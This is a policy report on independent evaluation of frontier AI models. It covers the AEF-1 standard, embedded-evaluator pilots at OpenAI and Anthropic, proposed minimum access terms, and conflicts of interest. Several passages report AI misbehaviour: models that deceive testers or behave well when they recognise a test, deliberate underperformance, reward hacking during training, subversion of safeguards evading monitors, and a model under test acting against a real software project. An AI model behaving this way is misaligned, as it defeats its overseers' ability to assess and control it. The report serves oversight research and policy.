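Researchers who study AI models have no equivalent of Article 40, so some evaluators have written their own terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research organization RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among the other founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

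AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish so readers can judge how independent the evaluation was.

### What AEF-1 requires

The minimum access is open-ended queries, meaning evaluators can put their own questions to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rest of this condition as enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, enough time for a thorough assessment and, ideally, access to the model's internals. Exploratory testing matters because a surprising answer often calls for an unplanned follow-up.

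SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each condition. It tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards, and also requests a version without safety filters or safety training. A dispute over a threshold finding is mostly about this second version. OpenAI notes that a modern model's performance also depends on its "harness", the software that controls how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. An evaluator without a good harness may underestimate the model.

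A developer can refuse such a request. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to assess a relevant ability or safeguard, it says so in its public report. It also discloses which versions it had access to, for how long, and how any limits on access probably affected its judgment of the risk.

On independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators may still accept money from the developer. SecureBio, for example, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test but never lets payment depend on the result.

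The evaluator also has to keep control of the methods, the analysis and the report. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers may not remove a result because it is unfavorable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone make a weapon. METR took a similar approach when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from its October assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much was missing.

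The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters, and AEF-1 is also part of a 2026 pilot at OpenAI. Evaluators control their own reports and disclosures, so they can adopt most of the standard by themselves, but not the access condition.

### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum later asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out terms for outside organizations to work inside AI companies as "embedded" evaluators. Several AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had already called for such evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatories when the Forum published it on 18 September 2026, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and later had more than 200.

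The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. That includes private conversations with employees and the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. They also want companies to embed several organizations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, have no other significant business with the company, and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

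Companies could redact published findings only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit suits software flaws, which maintainers can fix, but a method for making a weapon will be just as dangerous in a year. A company would need a way to withhold such a method permanently while releasing the evaluator's conclusion.

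### Why neither one is an access floor

Neither AEF-1 nor the letter guarantees that access will continue after a threshold finding. AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation that is already taking place. Adan and colleagues write that the standard "presupposes an evaluator with sufficient access". If a developer declares its model too dangerous for outsiders to test and refuses them all access, there is no evaluation, so nobody has broken the standard. If the developer instead allows five days with a heavily filtered version, an evaluator following SecureBio's practice must report that this access was not enough.

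Such a report is still useful. A reader who learns that the testers never saw the unfiltered model will give less weight to their agreement with the developer, and if several evaluators report the same refusal, journalists and regulators can see a pattern. But although the developer suffers some embarrassment, it keeps control over the evidence.

The letter comes closer, because a company that finds its model dangerous does not lock out its own risk assessors, so an evaluator with equivalent access would keep it too. But the letter does not mention threshold findings, binds no company, and covers only the evaluators a company has embedded. Companies have tended to describe outside testing as more discretionary. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how member firms use such assessments "where appropriate". Developers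 that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a firmer duty to admit evaluators, but they choose the evaluators, and the duty to give free access begins only after release.

### Three ways to describe the minimum

A developer needs a way to state the minimum access it promises, and Charnock's group proposed three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level can only send queries and read the answers, and they learn very little about how the model works. Evaluators at the middle level also get a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information about it. Those at the highest level can examine the internals fully and receive comprehensive information. The group believes these levels match the standards of access in the EU Code. A developer could promise never to go below the middle level, and an evaluator could tell whether it had kept that promise.

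A January 2026 paper by Brundage's group defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, and they cover a company's practices as well as its models. They are less suitable for setting a minimum level of access, because nobody can set up continuous verification in the week after a surprising test result. They could be useful for deciding how long a restriction may last. For example, a developer that wanted to withhold a model for a year might have to accept a higher level of assurance than one that wanted six weeks.

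The think tank RUSI has proposed a third approach, a matrix that plots access against risk. It can separate risks that a single ladder combines, such as theft of the weights and leaks of dangerous answers. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, funded the work.

The right minimum also depends on the claim in dispute. A biologist who wants to know whether a model can guide a novice needs its unfiltered answers and the developer's test records, but may have little use for its internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators do need internals to assess loss of control, because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well until its release. Internals could also matter for ordinary capability tests. An evaluator who saw only poor answers could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or was deliberately performing badly, and the developer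 could dismiss the result for that reason. The agreement should therefore specify the minimum access for each kind of danger.

### Researchers whom no developer has chosen

All of these scales describe what evaluators receive once someone has granted them access. Adan and colleagues examined how independent evaluators are when others control the computers, money or model access they depend on. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government testing institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never had more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running any models. Singapore and the UK led the main testing and analysis.

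The study's sample is small and includes only well-documented projects, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But its definition of control is a good test of a minimum level of access. The study counts resources as the evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. Free credits from an AI company qualify only in part. By the same standard, a place in a trusted access program would count for little if the developer could cancel it after an unwelcome report.

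A safe harbor would help researchers who already have an account. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators and standard evaluation practices. With a safe harbor, a researcher could test what Claude Fable 5's biology filter blocks without fear of a ban. It would not have helped a researcher who wanted to test Claude Mythos Preview but had no access to it. Every developer should offer a safe harbor because it is easy to provide, but it may protect almost nobody when the developer restricts access to the model.

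Mediated access would let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Researchers could apply to it even if the developer had rejected them or never heard of them.

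The clearinghouse would need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool their contributions in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and supplying the first capital. Pooling would make evaluators less dependent on the company they are testing, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole. A fee set by law would be safer than voluntary payments, because companies that disliked the results could not stop paying.

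### A possible floor for a model found dangerous

The table outlines one possible set of minimum terms. A finding of danger could change the conditions in the last column but could not cancel the access.

| Term | Minimum | What a finding of danger could change |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Three evaluators, one chosen by the developer and two by a clearinghouse from a list of vetted groups | Extra background checks |
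| Which version | The version with the fewest safeguards that the developer's own testers used, plus the tests and results behind the finding | Nothing |
| Where | A secure remote connection | A locked room at the developer's offices or a government site |
| How long | 20 working days, starting within 10 working days of the decision to restrict | A delay of up to 10 more working days, with written reasons |
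| What they publish | Conclusions, overall scores and any limits on access | Removal of dangerous details |

The minimum should apply whenever a developer withholds or restricts a model because it considers the model dangerous, whether or not it says the model has crossed a threshold. A rule that required a declared threshold would have missed Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's decision to withhold that model was made outside its framework. While the restriction lasts, the three evaluators should get another 20 days of access every six months, because the case for secrecy may weaken as other developers catch up.

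Letting the developer choose one of the three evaluators helps because it often knows who has the right expertise and can begin quickly. If it chose all three, it could leave out its critics. The rule on versions stops a company from relying on tests of a version that no outsider can examine. It does not require the company to build an unfiltered model for outsiders, which would create a new danger.

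The 20 days match the period the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, but evaluators can do little in that time without enough computing power. As calculated earlier, an evaluator needs 299 consecutive failures to rule out a 1% success rate. If each attempt takes four hours, this takes about 50 days when attempts run one after another, and about five days when ten run at a time. The developer should therefore supply enough capacity for the tests that the evaluators propose, up to a limit that the clearinghouse sets in advance.

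A voluntary promise could gain some legal force in California. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a developer that wrote this minimum of access into its framework and then ignored it might be breaking the law. An excluded evaluator could then show the authorities a specific commitment that the developer had broken.

### Joe Bak-Coleman's objections

More access does not help if the evaluators are reluctant to criticize the developer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum are independent enough. The post argues that staff move between AI companies and many of these organizations, and that many of the organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks from AI. People involved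 in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Five days after the first post, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found many gaps in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules.

One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone negotiating for a job there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for which METR recorded "No" on the checklist even though one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

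METR's answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own published disclosures. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts, which would naturally include a job negotiation. The checklist therefore leaves out more than the rule does. But busy people answer the questions they are asked, and a question about past work and job offers would be easy to add to the checklist.

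Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under test from financially controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. If a rival held shares in the evaluator, AEF-1 would only require disclosure. This matters for threshold findings because a rival could gain if the evaluator called the developer's model dangerous or dismissed the developer's warning as marketing. Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule that American heart specialists use when they write medical guidelines. Under that rule, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

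Bak-Coleman's most important objection is that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to soften a report so that the developer will invite it back. Disclosing this incentive does little to help, since almost every evaluator who depends on invitations shares it. Adan and colleagues cite a similar argument that researchers who rely on companies' infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access.

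An evaluator who wants another invitation is under pressure to agree with whatever the developer has said, so it may confirm an exaggerated danger as readily as it overlooks a real one. Suppose an invitation is worth 100 to an evaluator, and a critical report lowers the chance of getting one from 90% to 60% (all three figures are invented). Criticism then leaves the evaluator with an expected loss of 30. If a clearinghouse assigns places without asking the developer, criticism doesn't affect the chance of an invitation, and that loss disappears. An access floor with mediated places is thus a better answer to this objection than a longer disclosure form.

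There is some evidence that evaluators with deep access can resist the pressure. METR published its view that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, contrary to the company's conclusion at the time. One disagreement does not show how often other evaluators hold back, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms that evaluators chose not to write.

### When testing is itself the danger

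Outside tests can harm uninvolved people. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model acted against a real software project. The institute is among the world's most experienced evaluators, so a developer has good reason to ask how a smaller group would contain the same model. Securing the weights against theft would not remove this risk, because the model can do damage without being stolen.

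Guidance for evaluators has been slow to cover the problem. In the same month, government testing institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The document excludes tests of AI agents, including how to set up a sandbox, the closed environment meant to stop an agent from reaching real systems.

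Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

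More evaluators mean more chances of a leak. If each of ten groups has a 0.5% chance of leaking something dangerous, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%. If working in a locked room cuts each group's chance to 0.05%, the combined chance falls to about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups' risks are independent. But they show why a developer should be able to require evaluators to work in the locked room, and why it has a weaker case for refusing all ten groups once they agree to do so.

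OpenAI has tightened its rules for outside testing. Strict rules can be justified, but a developer that writes them after an evaluator applies can make them slightly too strict for that evaluator to meet. The agreed minimum should include security requirements set before anyone knows which model or critic they will affect. After an incident, the developer could suspend tests while it repaired the fault, and the clearinghouse could then decide when to resume them.

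### What evaluators should promise in return

An evaluator who receives a dangerous model takes on some of the developer's responsibility for it. The July incident suggests that evaluators have a duty to test agents only in closed environments, have a person who can stop a test at any time, and have someone else check the barriers before the test starts. If a model gets out anyway, the evaluator should tell the affected people and the developer immediately, and publish an account once that is safe. METR's disclosures about its own security are a good precedent.

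Evaluators should also accept that they cannot publish everything. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible, with enough detail for readers to judge a test's quality and limits and for others to repeat it where feasible. It makes an exception for details that would help someone misuse a model. The clearinghouse should settle disputes over that exception, because a developer may want to remove embarrassing results and an evaluator may want to publish a spectacular example.

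Bak-Coleman's criticisms support stricter rules about money and jobs. Evaluators should disclose any work for an AI company in the previous four years and any AI company shares that they or their close relatives hold. They should not negotiate for a job with the developer during the test or for six months afterward. Groups that a rival controls should not test the model. These rules will exclude some capable people in a small field, so the clearinghouse could let someone with a past tie to an AI company advise on the methods but not help decide the conclusion.

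To be fair to the developer, evaluators must say before the test which results would support the finding and which would count against it. They should publish the outcome either way. An evaluator who expected to expose an exaggeration but found a real danger would then have to report that the company was right. Evaluators should also correct their mistakes publicly, as SecureBio promises to do.

The clearinghouse, not the developer, should decide whether an evaluator has broken these promises. It could suspend a careless group and give its place to another from the vetted list, so one evaluator's mistake would not leave the model without outside testers.

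## OpenAI's 2026 pilot: outside evaluators on negotiated terms

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine parts of its work from inside the company. Less than three weeks later, one publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed its access. The dispute is about what the evaluators may see and publish, and it has no known link to a threshold finding. It is relevant to this report because OpenAI promised access and then decided for itself what that promise meant. It could do the same after declaring a model dangerous.

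### From Altman's pledge to the White House accord

Outsiders have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that a developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo therefore called for evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion.

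Anthropic was the first to pledge such access. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The phrase is generous but vague, since an engineer who trains models sees far more than an accountant does. Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but there is no danger in telling the public early that the company ran a poor test.

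In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

A second promise came from the White House on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the steps are voluntary, although according to the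 text it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
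| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for putting the standards in place, so the auditors may at first have little to check against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord is also a weaker promise than Altman's. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as described without seeing its models as an employee does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the pilot plausibly met the accord but clearly fell short of the pledge. He was still glad about the pilot, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators were credible.

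### What OpenAI agreed to provide

OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. Of the four organizations, only Goodfire is new to this report. It is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Models and records |
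|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
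| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside a model during training | The model's internal activity |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions, but it can also reward cheating that looks like success. METR's assignment is therefore useful, especially since METR can set its own priorities within the run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI agreed only on the outline of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

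Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about the talks.

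Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms publicly:

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Further access | Can ask to speak to more employees | Can ask for more of anything; OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
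| Describing limits | May explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | May report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure, but the two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. A harsh report in January could make that negotiation more difficult.

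Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as having "scoped rules". Neither organization has therefore misled the public about its access, and both will be able to explain afterward what was missing. Transluce plans to record its conditions using AEF-1.

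### Results the public will not see

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish any results about such models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

If Transluce found that a released model lies to its testers in 2% of trials and an internal-only model does so in 10%, the committee would learn both figures but the public would learn only the first. Transluce could say in general terms that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers could not tell whether the missing result was slightly worse or five times worse.

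OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons not to want an outsider describing a product before its launch. A delay would meet that concern, but Transluce's published terms give no end date for the ban. The ban covers the newest models, which outsiders know least about.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, which it can also approach directly. Most evaluators have had fewer options than this. An evaluator whom Anthropic turns away, for example, has no comparable route.

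Transluce calls the committee independent. The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* points out that only two of the foundation's 11 board members are not also on the company's board. The other nine have duties to the company's investors as well as to the nonprofit's mission. The committee may be more independent than the full board, but it is still part of the organization that controls OpenAI, so an appeal to it is not decided by an outside body.

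The committee's speed may be a bigger problem than its independence. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for the committee to decide an appeal. If a decision took three weeks, half the pilot would be over.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Employees can tell an evaluator which tests they distrust and which warnings their managers ignored. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

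Apollo's researchers can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

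The rule sensibly guards against publishing rumors as fact, since an employee may be mistaken or may know about only one part of a project. But it works badly for the information that OpenAI would least like to confirm. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it raised too many alarms. Apollo can report the gap in monitoring if the logs show it. If it can't access the logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and without that it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

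On 9 October, a month before the pilot began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had committed a "breach of trust" and broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). The firings gave OpenAI's staff another reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

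The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, they wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

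The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if a trusted evaluator receives them. But knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with METR can make employees more cautious, even if they don't believe the researchers' account.

The pilot's rules might help such an employee, because someone on the approved list knows that the conversation is allowed. But the company also knows who is talking. A confidential channel to the evaluators would be much better for a person with a serious complaint. OpenAI could still check the final report for secrets, without learning where each lead came from. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

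### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

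Chen's word "initial" could reconcile the two statements. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later, and Meinke may have taken the first offer for the whole offer. But OpenAI's November announcement of what it would provide "for the first stage" of Apollo's assessment covered "models" in the plural, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than the announced first stage.

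OpenAI could still argue that it had kept to the wording of its promise, which covered "selected" models and "relevant" training data without saying who would decide what was relevant. A promise of the training data for three named models would have left much less room for dispute.

The difference affects what Apollo could conclude. It planned to test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which here means undermining their developers' safeguards.
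2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

One part of one model's training is relevant mainly to the first claim, and only to some of it. Checking the third claim requires records of how staff used the models, and checking the fourth requires the monitoring systems and examples of reasoning that those systems should catch.

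Even for the first claim, a narrow check gives little reassurance. Suppose a model's training has five parts, and each has an independent 10% chance of rewarding subversion (invented figures). The chance that at least one part rewards it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If Apollo examines one part perfectly and finds nothing wrong, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A company could truthfully announce that outside evaluators had found no problem, even though most of the original doubt remained.

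Nightingale came to a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes, describing the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale also wrote that the offer was less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already described the terms as falling short of what it considers a credible evaluation of this kind. Apollo still signed, which was a defensible choice for a first pilot but left it with less to bargain with once the work was due to begin.

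Asked about the complaint, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Her answer did not address how many models Apollo would see. The talks were still going on when Faisal's article appeared on 5 December, so OpenAI may still widen access.

Faisal connects the dispute to OpenAI's position on regulation. The company has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organizations such as Apollo. The government's testing center is small, so the first claim has some force. But hosting outside organizations can keep the industry safe only if they see enough to challenge the developer's conclusions.

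Apollo's one effective form of leverage was OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo called this an essential part of the pilot. If the contract had made the terms confidential, outsiders might have learned about the narrower scope only from the final report, four months later, or not at all.

### Anthropic's own pledge

Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny as Altman's because it prompted his. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's AI research, published on 5 November, is the best public evidence of how the company treats evaluators with private access. METR saw confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication.

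That is substantial access, and NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. But it does not show that METR had the same access as an employee. An employee working on the same question could ask any colleague for help, follow an unexpected lead into another team's records, and read the arguments that preceded a decision. An evaluator who is given a set of documents, even secret ones, has to rely on someone else to have chosen the right ones.

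There is too little public evidence to conclude that Anthropic has kept its pledge, though it would be unfair to assume that it has broken it. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing terms like those Transluce published for OpenAI, including which systems evaluators can open, which employees they can speak to without permission, and what they have requested and not received. The White House deadlines will not settle the matter, because Anthropic could meet its commitment under the accord by hiring an auditor by 31 December, without giving any evaluator employee-level access.

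### If OpenAI declared a model too dangerous to test

If OpenAI announced that a new model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that no outsider could test it, the November agreements would help very little with checking the claim. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards", meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they did not. None of the four organizations is assigned to test whether a model can break into a well-defended network or help someone make a weapon.

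The evaluators would also have no clear right to the new model. Apollo receives models that OpenAI selects, METR's first assessment concerns one training run, and Transluce has to ask for anything beyond its original list. OpenAI could refuse Transluce's request on grounds of danger, and Transluce could appeal only to the company's own executives and the foundation's committee. Transluce would be in a slightly better position if it already had the model, because OpenAI has promised it six weeks with at least one internal-only model. But the published terms don't name that model or prevent OpenAI from replacing it with a safer one.

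The bar on publication would become much more restrictive, because a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous to release remains internal-only, and Transluce could not publish any results about it. If OpenAI said publicly that the model was unprecedentedly dangerous and Transluce's test results suggested otherwise, Transluce could tell only the committee. It is less clear whether the bar would apply if OpenAI gave the model to a few approved customers, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model would no longer be purely internal, but OpenAI might argue that it had not been released.

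Transluce's access to records should be easier to preserve. Transcripts and test results can contain dangerous passages, but someone can remove those, and a stolen transcript is far less useful to an attacker than a stolen model. An evaluator with only the records could still check whether OpenAI had scored its tests correctly. METR checked Anthropic's scoring and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

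If OpenAI withheld a model as too dangerous to test, the right to describe refusals would probably be weakened the least. Transluce could report that it had asked for the model, that OpenAI had declined, and that it therefore could not confirm the danger. OpenAI could ask for redactions of non-public information, but it could hardly claim that the model's existence was secret after announcing the finding itself. The report would stop OpenAI from implying that its embedded evaluators agreed, though it would not show whether the company was right.

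OpenAI and Transluce could improve these terms when they negotiate the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. The most useful addition would be a rule allowing Transluce to test any public claim OpenAI makes about an unreleased model and publish its conclusion, with dangerous details removed. OpenAI could still keep its unreleased models confidential, as long as it did not use them to make claims that nobody else could check.
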